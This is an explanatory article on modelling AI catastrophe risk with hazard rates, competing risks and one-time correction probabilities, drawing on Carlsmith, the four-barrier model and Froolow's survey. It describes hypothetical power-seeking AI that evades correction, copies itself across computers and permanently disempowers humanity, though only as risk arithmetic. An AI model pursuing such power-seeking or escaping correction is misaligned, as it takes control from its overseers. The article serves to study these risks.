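# Hazard rates and one-time correction probabilities in estimates of AI catastrophe risk

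## What is a hazard rate, and how does it differ from a one-time chance of correction?

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk gives the chance that advanced AI systems cause an irreversible disaster for humanity, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many published estimates break the disaster into steps. Somebody has to build dangerous systems, the systems have to misbehave, and society has to fail to stop them. The last step often gets a single number, the one-time correction probability, which is the chance that people correct dangerous failures before the failures become irreversible.

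A hazard rate is another way to express the same risk. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. It is the basic quantity in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people or machines last before they die or break. Actuaries use it for deaths at a given age, and engineers use it for component failures. For AI, the hazard rate can rise as systems grow more capable and fall as safeguards accumulate. The total risk comes from adding up the rate over the dangerous period.

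### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith gives a detailed example of the one-time form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimates the chance that AI systems that seek power over humans will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans based on a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would bring them. He calls these "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He defines a system as misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways that nobody intended.

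He divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
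| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
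| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 percent. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he attached a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He did not give new figures for the premises.

He treated these numbers as rough. With low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his own central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. He also warned that because it is hard to vividly imagine premises 1 to 4 all being true, people may give premise 5 a probability that fits today's world instead. People also hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. But using very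 few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

Carlsmith introduces correction in premise 5, using the word for cases in which people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. Some correction is easy, as when a lab notices that a system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Correcting a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be far harder. Carlsmith also expects correction to lead to more correction. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws, and governments might agree on bans that would have seemed out of the question a year earlier. He compares this to nuclear power, where a few prominent accidents led countries like the United States to build much less of it.

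By the time the calculation gets to premise 5, misaligned systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas. What remains open is whether matters go on from there to permanent disempowerment. He gave this 40 percent. In an appendix he turned the argument round into a series of ways in which things could go well, and there the complement appears: a 60 percent chance that the power-seeking does not scale that far. This 60 percent serves as the one-time correction probability in his model. Writing c for it, the whole estimate becomes

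P = 0.135 × (1 − c) × 0.95,

where 0.135 is the chance of reaching the trillion-dollar failures at all. With c at 0.6, P is 5.1 percent. Raising c to 0.8 halves P to 2.6 percent, and lowering it to 0.2 doubles P to 10.3 percent. If Carlsmith's whole revision of 2022 had fallen on this one number (he did not say that it did), c would have had to drop from 60 percent to below about 22.

The 60 percent doesn't match society's response exactly. It also includes futures in which the AI systems fail on their own, because they cannot get enough computing power or money, or cannot hide what they are doing. And it leaves out the part of society's response that falls under premise 4. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", in which people catch weaker systems misbehaving, and trillion-dollar failures happen only if the world has responded to those inadequately. The size of the correction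 number therefore depends on how Carlsmith divides the argument into premises. In a shorter version with three premises, Carlsmith put the chance that deployed misaligned systems go on to cause the catastrophe at 20 percent. That makes the complement 80 percent instead of 60, but the overall risk estimate is still about 5 percent.

### Four barriers

The more recent *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) decomposes the risk in the opposite direction, starting from destruction and working back to four barriers, any one of which would be enough to save humanity. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for AI ever to become powerful enough to destroy us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Alignment, in the paper's usage, means that extremely powerful systems exist but have no goal that destroying humanity would serve. Oversight means that some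 systems do have such a goal, and people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity perishes only if all four barriers fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins in turn, where humanity survives if a coin lands heads and has to toss the next one if it lands tails. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of tails, each conditional on the earlier coins having landed tails.

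They then try out several sets of numbers. Someone who gives each barrier an even chance of holding gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. At a 10 percent chance for each barrier the risk of destruction is about 66 percent, and at 90 percent it is one in ten thousand. An "alignment fan" who gives the barriers 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent in order ends up at 21.6 percent. Disagreements that look moderate at each barrier therefore compound: the 10 percent and 90 percent cases differ by a factor of nine at each step and by a factor of 6,561 in the product. (One worked range contains a slip. For chances of survival between 5 and 25 percent at every barrier, the paper has destruction at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower end should be about 32.)

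None of these figures is a measurement, and the paper bases its conclusion that the risk is at least about 5 percent on an argument about what a reader can reasonably believe. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the total risk under 5 percent, one must then be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will succeed. Cappelen and colleagues think this is a strong claim, given the difficulties facing both. A reader who finds those difficulties less serious could accept the arithmetic and still put the risk below 5 percent.

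The resemblance to Carlsmith's original total is a coincidence. He was estimating the risk of catastrophe by 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, a period they relied on again in their reply to critics. They also define destruction differently. Their definition includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice, but excludes a future in which AI systems hold political control and let people run their own lives.

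Society's response appears at two of the four barriers. A cultural plateau may follow an accident that frightens governments into a ban. Small accidents are likely but unlikely to bring about a ban, while an accident big enough to do so is less likely to happen. The other barrier, oversight, is close to what Carlsmith means by correction. The philosophers argue that most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and that even a small chance of failure accumulates if systems keep running for thousands of years. They also expect safety to fall behind from time to time as systems acquire new capabilities, and enough of these dangerous periods would make destruction probable even if safety is ahead most of the time. They are describing a risk that recurs and varies over time, but in the final multiplication they return to a single probability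 for oversight.

### From a monthly rate to a total

The hazard rate, usually written λ(t), where t is the date, expresses a recurring risk directly. Earlier economists applied it to environmental catastrophes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, applies it to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its introductory example has a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for one year.

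If 1,000 copies of the world all faced this rate, about 10 would suffer the catastrophe in the first month. In the second month the rate would apply to the remaining 990, so the expected loss would be 9.9 worlds, and in the third month it would be slightly smaller. After twelve months about 886 worlds would remain, so the survival probability for the year is about 0.886 and the catastrophe probability P is about 11.4 percent. P is less than 12 percent because each month's rate applies only to the worlds that are left.

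Counting month by month is slightly crude, since a catastrophe can happen on any day. Dividing the monthly rate by about thirty and counting daily lowers the yearly figure from 11.36 percent to 11.31 percent. Using hours or minutes hardly changes it further. As the intervals shrink, the probability of surviving the year approaches e^(−0.12), where e is the constant 2.718..., which appears whenever a quantity shrinks in proportion to what is left of it.

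The 0.12 in the exponent is the cumulative hazard, H. For a constant rate it is simply the rate times the length of the period, here 0.01 × 12. If the rate changes, one adds up the pieces: six months at 0.01 followed by six months at 0.03 give 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. On a graph of the hazard rate against time, H is the area under the curve. Whatever shape the curve has, the survival probability is e^(−H), and so

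P = 1 − e^(−H).

This gives 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, for Gan's example and about 21 percent for the year in which the rate triples halfway through.

| Cumulative hazard H | Survival probability e^(−H) | Catastrophe probability P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.12 | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 1.386 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 95.0% |

The cumulative hazard H and the probability P are nearly equal when H is small, so they are easy to confuse. The difference between them grows as H increases. H is not a probability because it has no upper limit, whereas P stays below 100 percent for any finite H. The hazard rate is not a probability either, because its value depends on the unit of time, so 0.01 per month is the same rate as 0.12 per year.

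Inverting the formula converts a probability into a cumulative hazard: H = −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm. Gan needs this step because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, states its risk as a probability. In a worked example, the group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent during a full-speed takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.386. The group estimates that this period would last 18 months, so the hazard rate would have to average about 0.077 a month.

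The same arithmetic applies to the worry about oversight over very long periods. At a constant hazard of one in a thousand a year, H reaches 3 after 3,000 years and P is 95 percent. To keep P at 5 percent over that period, the rate would have to average about one in 58,000 a year.

### Why hazards add

Surviving a year means surviving the first half and then the second, so the two survival probabilities multiply. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, each half-year has a cumulative hazard of 0.06 and a survival probability of e^(−0.06). The probability of surviving the year is therefore e^(−0.06) × e^(−0.06) = e^(−0.12). The hazards add because multiplying powers of e adds their exponents.

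Catastrophe probabilities, unlike hazards, can't simply be added across periods. If each half-year taken by itself carries a 5.8 percent risk, adding the two gives 11.6 percent, but the true risk for the year is 11.3 percent. The sum is too high because it applies the second half-year's risk even to worlds where a catastrophe already happened in the first. With larger risks, the sum can exceed 100 percent. Three successive periods, each with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe for worlds that reach it, would sum to 150 percent. The hazard in each period is ln 2, or 0.693, so the total hazard is 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe is 87.5 percent.

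Hazard rates from different sources add. If neither of two kinds of failure has yet led to catastrophe, and their rates this month are 0.01 and 0.02, the combined rate is 0.03. Gan relies on this to separate state hazard, which builds up with time spent at a level of AI capability, from step hazard, which builds up with each gain in capability.

This arithmetic treats the catastrophe as happening at most once. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same formula for P, defines the catastrophe as an "absorbing" loss of human control. In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave. Once humans have permanently lost control of AI systems, they cannot lose it again, and later safeguards cannot help them. This is why the definition of the hazard rate includes the condition "given that it has not happened yet".

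If the world can recover each time a certain kind of failure happens, H is the average number of failures to expect over the period, so a value of 1.386 means about 1.4 failures on average. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, an average above one makes no sense as a count, and the useful quantity is e^(−H), the chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen during the period. Of the outcomes Carlsmith considers, trillion-dollar failures could in principle happen several times, but permanent human disempowerment could happen only once.

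### What goes in and what comes out

A one-time estimate lists the steps to catastrophe and gives each a probability, conditional on the steps before it. Society's response is one of those probabilities, or part of several. Together they give the probability of catastrophe by a date, or over a period, that the author has fixed in advance. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and got 5 percent by 2070. His premises contain no other date, though a later version by Froolow adds dates to them.

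The hazard form takes as input a hazard rate for every moment between a start date and an end date. This rate reflects society's response to the extent that the response lowers it, which can be by different amounts at different times. The output is the cumulative hazard, H, which gives the probability of catastrophe, P, by the end date or any earlier date. One can convert P back into H, but not into a unique path for the rate. For example, a rate of 0.12 a month for one month gives the same H, and so the same P, as a rate of 0.01 a month for a year.

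## What does a single correction probability leave out?

A one-time correction probability also leaves out timing. Carlsmith's 60 percent would be the same whether the struggle with power-seeking AI took three weeks or thirty years to settle. A model can include timing by giving correction its own rate, alongside the rate of catastrophe, so that whichever happens first determines the outcome.

Medical statisticians call this a competing-risks problem. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in diabetic patients on dialysis. Of the 636 patients on placebo, 243 had a stroke, a non-fatal heart attack or a cardiac death, 129 died of another cause first, and 264 had none of these events before observation ended. A patient who dies of an infection cannot later have a stroke, so the number of strokes depends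 on both the stroke rate and the rate of death from other causes.

Here, correction means an event that permanently ends the danger, such as a reliable solution to alignment or a ban that holds. This is a strong simplification. Gan, for example, instead models safety knowledge as accumulating gradually.

### The chance that correction comes first

Suppose correction arrives at a constant rate r and catastrophe at a constant hazard rate λ, both per year, and neither has happened yet. In a short interval of length dt, the chance of correction is r dt and the chance of catastrophe is λ dt. If the interval is short enough, the chance of both in the same interval is negligible, so something happens with probability (r + λ) dt. Given that something happens, the chance that it is correction is r dt divided by (r + λ) dt, and the dt cancels. If nothing happens, the world enters the next interval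 in exactly the position it was in before, and the same fraction applies again. So whenever the wait ends,

P(correction first) = r / (r + λ).

Integrating over time gives the same answer. The two rates add, so the chance that neither event has happened by time t is e^(−(r + λ)t). Multiplying this by r dt gives the chance that correction happens first, between t and t + dt, and integrating over all t gives r/(r + λ).

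MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013), a recorded probability class, presents the problem as a race and extends it to three runners. Each runner's chance of finishing first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The textbook chapter *Exponential Distributions* gives a second property that matters more here, which is that which runner wins is statistically independent of the finishing time. Learning that the race ended early therefore doesn't change the odds of who won. The odds of winning also can't be used on their own to work out how long the race will take.

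The same structure appears outside AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines the value of pausing science for a year, given a period in which genetically engineered pandemics could cause extinction. One of its equations contains the factor (1 − p)/(1 − p(1 − d)), where d is the yearly chance of extinction and 1 − p is the yearly chance of leaving the period. This factor is the chance of leaving before extinction, calculated in whole years. With a 15 percent yearly chance of leaving and a 10 percent yearly chance of extinction, it is about 64 percent, whereas r/(r + λ) gives 60 percent. The yearly calculation gives a higher figure because it puts the chance of leaving before the chance of extinction within each year. Calculating by month, with a twelfth of each chance, lowers the figure to 60.3 percent.

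### Two worlds with the same 60 percent

In a hypothetical slow world, correction has a rate of 0.15 a year and catastrophe a rate of 0.10. In a fast world, both rates are ten times higher, so correction has a rate of 1.5 a year, which means the average wait for it would be eight months if nothing else could happen first. The chance that correction comes first is 60 percent in both worlds.

| | Slow world | Fast world |
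|---|---|---|
| Correction rate r, per year | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Hazard rate λ, per year | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Correction comes first | 60% | 60% |
| Average wait until one or the other happens | 4 years | about 5 months |
| Catastrophe within one year | 8.8% | 36.7% |
| Catastrophe within five years | 28.5% | 40.0% |
| Correction comes first if it cannot begin for two years | 49% | 8% |

The last row shows the largest difference. If nobody can correct anything for two years, the world first has to get through those two years with only the hazard running. In the slow world the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, and after that the race is the same as before, so the chance of correction is 0.82 × 0.6, or 49 percent. In the fast world only e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, of worlds survive the wait, which leaves 8 percent. For a delay of d years the general formula is

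P(correction first) = e^(−λd) × r / (r + λ).

The second factor is the single correction probability, which the delay doesn't change. The delay lowers only the first factor, which depends on the hazard rate. Halving the chance of correction takes a delay of nearly seven years in the slow world and a little over eight months in the fast world. Two forecasters who both say "60 percent" could therefore disagree about whether a two-year delay is tolerable, and a reader couldn't tell from that number alone.

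The two worlds also differ in their risk before a short deadline. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, and over a period that long both worlds would come close to their final 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Over a single year, however, the risk in the fast world is four times that in the slow one, mostly because 78 percent of slow worlds have seen neither event by then, compared with 8 percent of fast ones.

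### Rates that change

Neither rate is likely to stay constant. Write R(t) for the correction rate added up from the start to time t, and H(t) for the cumulative hazard over the same time. The chance that neither event has happened by t is then e^(−R(t) − H(t)), and

P(correction first) = ∫ r(t) e^(−R(t) − H(t)) dt,

with the integral running from the start to whatever end date one chooses, or forever. Each moment contributes the correction rate at that moment, weighted by the chance that the matter is still open. Kipourou, Charvat and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models*, use this integral for deaths from cancer and from other causes. The two-year delay is a simple case, in which r(t) is zero until year two and constant afterwards.

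Allignol and colleagues suggest reading the integral as a two-step procedure. The first step uses the sum of the two rates to draw the date on which either correction or catastrophe happens. The second step decides which one it was by tossing a coin that lands on correction with probability r/(r + λ), using the rates on that date. So if both rates rise steeply but keep the same ratio, the eventual chance of correction stays at 60 percent, provided that one of the two is bound to happen eventually. If the ratio changes, the chance of correction depends on the ratio during the years when the first event is likely to happen. A correction rate that becomes very high in year ten helps a lot in the slow world, where neither event has happened by then in 8 percent of cases, but makes almost no difference in the fast one.

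The procedure also explains a result that Allignol and colleagues describe as hard to interpret. A treatment can lower the rates of two competing events and still make patients more likely to eventually suffer one of them. Suppose some measure in the slow world cuts the hazard rate from 0.10 to 0.08 but also cuts the correction rate from 0.15 to 0.06, perhaps because it hampers safety research too. The chance of catastrophe in the first year falls from 8.8 to 7.5 percent. But the eventual chance of catastrophe rises from 40 to 57 percent, because the slightly lower yearly risk lasts for many more years. The cumulative chance of catastrophe becomes higher with the measure than without it after about five years, so a forecaster with a three-year horizon would conclude that the measure reduces risk, while one with a thirty-year horizon would conclude that it increases risk.

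When an event has no competing events, its hazard rate determines its probability through P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated over time. Kipourou and colleagues point out that when causes compete, the risk from each one depends on the rates of all of them. In the slow world, a hazard of 0.10 a year with no correction would make catastrophe practically certain in the long run. With correction at 0.15 a year, the long-run probability of catastrophe is 40 percent.

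The formula for P still holds if H is calculated from the average hazard across all the worlds that have so far escaped catastrophe. A growing share of these worlds have been corrected and face no hazard. After four years, about half the surviving slow worlds are still uncorrected, so the average hazard has dropped to 0.049 a year. After ten years it is 0.013. Summed over all time, the average hazard gives an H of 0.51, so P is 1 − e^(−0.51), or 40 percent. An outside observer who cannot tell whether the danger is over would see a hazard that falls gradually, even though in every world it drops from 0.10 to zero in one day.

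### Froolow's race

In October 2022, a modeller with a background in health economics who writes as Froolow made an early attempt to put dates into Carlsmith's argument. In *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, Froolow (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, to spend ten minutes estimating the steps to catastrophe. Unusually, the survey also asked for years. One question asked when it would first be possible to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability across the board, and know that it is aligned. Another asked when somebody would invent a test for misalignment good enough that nobody would be tempted to deploy a system that failed it. A month earlier, the forecaster Eli Lifland had written in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022) that he knew of no survey that asked how the level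 of AI risk varies with timelines.

Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as experts or marginal experts. They estimated a 17.8 percent chance of catastrophe once AGI is invented, with a little under 10 percent from an AI outside human control and the rest from deliberate misuse. Experts and non-experts agreed on most steps but not on correction. Non-experts gave roughly even odds that humanity could correct a misbehaving AI, while experts put the chance of failure at three in four. This disagreement accounted for almost all of the difference between the groups' overall risk estimates.

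Froolow then used the answers in an essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He compared Carlsmith's model to a hurdles race with a single runner, who either clears every hurdle and destroys humanity or falls on the way. What decides the future, he argued, is who finishes first, and there are several runners:

- Out-of-control AI has to clear the steps in Carlsmith's argument, and each step now takes time as well as having a probability.
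- Alignment finishes when somebody finds a solution so complete that the risk of out-of-control AI drops to zero.
- Unrelated catastrophes include a permanent totalitarian regime, which can come at any time, and human extinction from something other than AI, such as a pandemic or an asteroid, which the model counts only after AGI exists. This group also includes the deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate people, which the model tests for once, at the moment when AI would cause a catastrophe.

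The simulation ran thousands of times. Each time, it drew dates at random from the respondents' answers, calculated when each of the competing events would occur, and recorded which came first. AGI always arrived before 2070, because that was a premise of the contest question. Froolow held the probability of each step fixed at the survey average and let only the dates vary, so that any change in the result would come from the structure of the model.

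With the dates ignored, the survey's numbers gave a 9.8 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. With the race, the risk was 6.7 percent, a fall of nearly a third. (The essay once calls this an increase of about 30 percent, but its own figures show a decrease.)

Part of the fall comes from the spread of the dates. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on the wording of the question, and alignment in 2060. If every respondent had given the median dates, alignment would always arrive a few years too late to affect the estimate. But about 20 percent of respondents dated alignment strictly before catastrophe, and a few more put the two almost together, so a simulation that draws from the whole range includes runs in which alignment comes first. Only one respondent expected alignment before AGI, so nearly all of these runs depend on a gap of some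 years between the first AGI and the catastrophe.

The other part comes from the additional runners. Froolow acknowledged that quite a lot of the lost probability had moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or totalitarian rule. The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly notes in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* that an ultra-lethal pandemic could wipe out civilisation before AI does. A world that avoids an AI catastrophe this way has not been corrected in any useful sense, so the drop from 9.8 to 6.7 percent overstates how much safer humanity is in the new model. Under the three-runner formula, adding an unrelated catastrophe at 0.01 a year lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 40 to 38.5 percent in the slow world, but by less than a quarter of a percentage point in the fast world.

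Froolow also ran the model with AGI fixed at two extreme dates, 2024 and 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk from out-of-control AI. He calculated that each year of delay raised the chance of a good AI future by about 0.1 percentage points, though he doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support the figure. The mechanism is the reverse of the two-year delay, because people can work on alignment while the hazard from AGI is still zero. If only correction could occur in those 46 years, a constant rate of about 1.5 percent a year would be enough to halve the risk. Alignment's true contribution must be smaller, since a totalitarian takeover can also happen in that time. The effect was much weaker for people who expected catastrophe soon, as one would expect if alignment takes years to work.

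### How much weight the result can bear

The survey was small and informal, and Froolow listed several faults in it. Some questions were ambiguous, and respondents differed over what "alignment" meant. Ten of the 42 respondents expected AGI in 2070 or later, although the contest question assumed it would come sooner. The model counted those who gave no date for alignment as believing it was impossible, which may not be what they meant.

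The safety researcher Thomas Kwa raised further objections in a comment under the survey. The alignment question asked for a method that provably creates aligned systems, and he thought that far less than proof would be enough. Respondents who took the wording literally would have given dates that are too late, so the model would understate the chance that alignment is solved in time. He also thought that a test for misalignment might not end the danger, because people might distrust the result and deploy the system anyway. This second objection matters less for the main run, which relies on alignment alone. In an exploratory version, Froolow also counted such a test, and the risk fell considerably further.

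Kwa also had trouble with the survey's question about correction, which allowed only one number. He put the chance that a misaligned AGI would go on to disempower humanity at 70 percent, but he would have said more than 80 percent for a sufficiently capable system. He wrote that the first AGI would probably not be that capable, and that more powerful systems would follow over days or years, depending on the speed of progress. He was describing a hazard that rises with time.

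Another problem is double counting. *Safety timelines*, a post by the research group Apart Research whose idea Froolow took up, warns that many published estimates of doom already assume that people will work on safety, usually without saying so. If the probabilities Froolow's respondents gave already allowed for alignment arriving in time, the race deducts that possibility a second time. He tried to prevent this by reserving the alignment step in the original sequence for the case in which alignment is trivially easy. It is unclear whether respondents made the same distinction. Their direct estimates of the overall risk were close to the product of their separate steps, but that would be expected whether they had ignored timing altogether or built it into every answer.

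The dates themselves are unreliable. Apart Research assumed that alignment would be solved around 2037, give or take ten years, after a few people at a meeting in London had offered dates no later than that. It compared this distribution, which it called illustrative, with dates from the forecasting site Metaculus for a weak form of AGI, and found a 59 percent chance that alignment would come first. *AI safety and timelines*, an older Metaculus overview, reports that the site's forecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that the control problem would be solved before the first AGI. The definitions differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

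Allignol and colleagues explain that drawing a separate date for each event gives correct results if the dates are independent and have the right rates, but that data on which event came first cannot, in general, show whether the dates are independent. For AI there is good reason to think they are not. Kwa expected alignment work to speed up dramatically once researchers had AGI-like systems to experiment on, which would tie the alignment date to the AGI date. If early AGI also brings early alignment, the head start that produced the halving between 2024 and 2070 would help less than the model suggests.

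A more realistic structure need not lower the risk, either. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the four-barrier model of Cappelen and colleagues, Grossi (2025) also criticises "linear" models of this kind, but he argues that for somebody with no information about the barriers, the dependence between them makes destruction more probable than it first appears. Froolow's result is best read as showing that the structure can change an estimate by a third even when every step probability stays the same. Froolow himself drew the stronger conclusion that leaving out time leads to a significant overestimate of the risk. He considered his model probably more suitable than the standard approach, especially for questions with a deadline, but advised caution about his specific numbers.

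Froolow also thought that Carlsmith's simpler model was preferable in some respects. His simulated race treats alignment as a single discovery that arrives after a certain number of years, but progress might come in many steps and depend more on money or expertise than on time. The simulation also leaves out governments, which could respond to the danger by changing the funding for alignment research. Carlsmith expected serious incidents to provoke a response, but in Froolow's simulation the date when alignment is solved stays the same, however much damage an AI has done after clearing most of its hurdles.

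## How do rising capability and growing safeguards together set total risk?

Protection against an AI catastrophe may build up gradually rather than come from a single discovery, as it does in Froolow's simulation. In the simplest model of gradual protection, growing capability raises the hazard rate by a constant percentage each year, and growing safeguards lower it by another constant percentage.

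### The exponential model

If the hazard rate starts at λ0, rising capability alone brings it to λ0e^(gt) after t years, so its logarithm rises linearly with slope g. At g = 0.3, the hazard grows by 35 percent a year, doubles every 2.3 years and reaches 20 times its starting value in a decade.

Safeguards, S(t), multiply the hazard by e^(−S), so each additional 0.69 of S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* measures safety knowledge on this scale and models it as growing by about 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year. The yearly figure also appears in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a related model of verified restraint in AI development. At this rate, a year of safety research would cut every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The rate comes from fitting the model to a judgement about the overall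 risk, and nobody has observed it in real safety research.

If safeguards accumulate at a constant rate s from the first day, S = st, and the hazard rate is

λ(t) = λ0 × e^(gt) × e^(−st) = λ0 e^((g − s)t).

A constant s is a strong assumption. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety knowledge grows steadily only if the share of effort going to safety stays the same and stronger AI doesn't change how productive that effort is. A response that starts late would break the assumption too.

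The cumulative hazard H(T) is the area under this curve from 0 to T. The integral of e^((g − s)t) is e^((g − s)t)/(g − s), and subtracting its value at t = 0 from its value at t = T gives

H(T) = λ0 (e^((g − s)T) − 1) / (g − s).

When s equals g the formula becomes zero divided by zero, but in that case the hazard never changes and H(T) is simply λ0T.

Take a starting hazard of 0.02 a year, with g = 0.3, and follow it for ten years and beyond.

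| | No new safeguards (s = 0) | Safeguards keep pace (s = 0.3) | Safeguards grow faster (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate in year 10, per year | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Cumulative hazard over 10 years | 1.27 | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| Catastrophe within 10 years | 72% | 18% | 6% |
| Catastrophe within 20 years | nearly 100% | 33% | 6.4% |
| Catastrophe within 50 years | nearly 100% | 63% | 6.4% |
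| Catastrophe at any time | 100% | 100% | 6.4% |

Any s below 0.3 leads to certain catastrophe in the long run, although weak safeguards do buy time. With s = 0.2, the risk is 29 percent after ten years instead of 72, but it reaches 98 percent after thirty. Keeping pace isn't enough either, because a constant hazard goes on adding 0.02 to H every year. Only when s exceeds g does the cumulative hazard have a finite limit. The term e^((g − s)T) then shrinks to nothing as T grows, which leaves

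H(∞) = λ0 / (s − g).

In the example this is 0.02/0.3, or 0.067. The total risk is the same as if the initial hazard had lasted 3.3 years and then stopped.

The cases also differ in when the risk arrives. Without new safeguards, half of the ten-year cumulative hazard falls in the last two years and two months. With s = 0.6, half of the cumulative hazard over all time falls in the first two years and four months. Most of the risk has then passed by year five, so a forecaster who wanted to lower the total would look at the starting hazard and at early action.

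Even when the limit is finite, the risk can be high. If s is 0.31, just above g, the limit is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which means an 86 percent chance of catastrophe. The first decade would not reveal whether s was above g, because the ten-year risks are similar at 19.0, 18.1 and 17.3 percent for s values of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. Over all time, the risk reaches 100 percent for the first two values and 86 percent for the third.

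### A hazard that falls too slowly

In the exponential model, a falling hazard always has a finite total, but with other kinds of decline the total can be infinite. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner state the general condition in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which asks how technological progress affects the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. Humanity has a chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever only if H, added up over all time, is finite. This requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough.

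One of their examples has a hazard equal to A × x. The first factor, A = (1 + t)^k, stands for technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances. The second, x = (1 + t)^(−2), stands for policies and tools that make the world safer as time passes, whatever happens to A. Multiplying them gives (1 + t)^(k − 2). As written, the hazard starts at 1 a year, which is very high, so the figures below scale it by 0.05. Integrating gives

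H(T) = 0.05 ((1 + T)^(k − 1) − 1) / (k − 1),

or 0.05 × ln(1 + T) when k is exactly 1. The total is finite only if k is below 1.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate in year 10, per year | 0.0014 | 0.0045 | 0.015 |
| Catastrophe within 10 years | 6.7% | 11% | 21% |
| Catastrophe within 100 years | 8.6% | 21% | 60% |
| Catastrophe within 1,000 years | 9.2% | 29% | 95% |
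| Catastrophe at any time | 9.5% | 100% | 100% |

The hazard falls forever in all three columns. At k = 1.5 it drops from 5 percent a year to 1.5 percent after a decade and 0.5 percent after a century, but catastrophe is still certain eventually because each halving of the hazard takes longer than the one before. The first halving takes three years, the second takes twelve and the third takes forty-eight. In the exponential model, every halving takes the same number of years.

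Suppose someone measured the hazard at the start and again after ten years, and got the 0.05 and 0.015 in the right-hand column. An exponential curve through the same two points falls by about 11 percent a year and implies a 25 percent risk over the decade, not far from the power law's 21 percent. Over all time, however, the exponential curve implies a 34 percent risk and the power law 100 percent. Two measurements aren't enough to choose between the curves, and even with a good record of the first ten years, we would still have to guess how the hazard declines after that.

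Whether the total is finite or infinite can also be a misleading guide to near-term risk. At k = 1 catastrophe is certain eventually, but the risk takes about a million years to reach 50 percent. For this century, s = 0.31 in the exponential model is more worrying than k = 1 here, even though its total is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the example to show that speeding up A without x can destroy all chance of survival.

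### Consumption against safety

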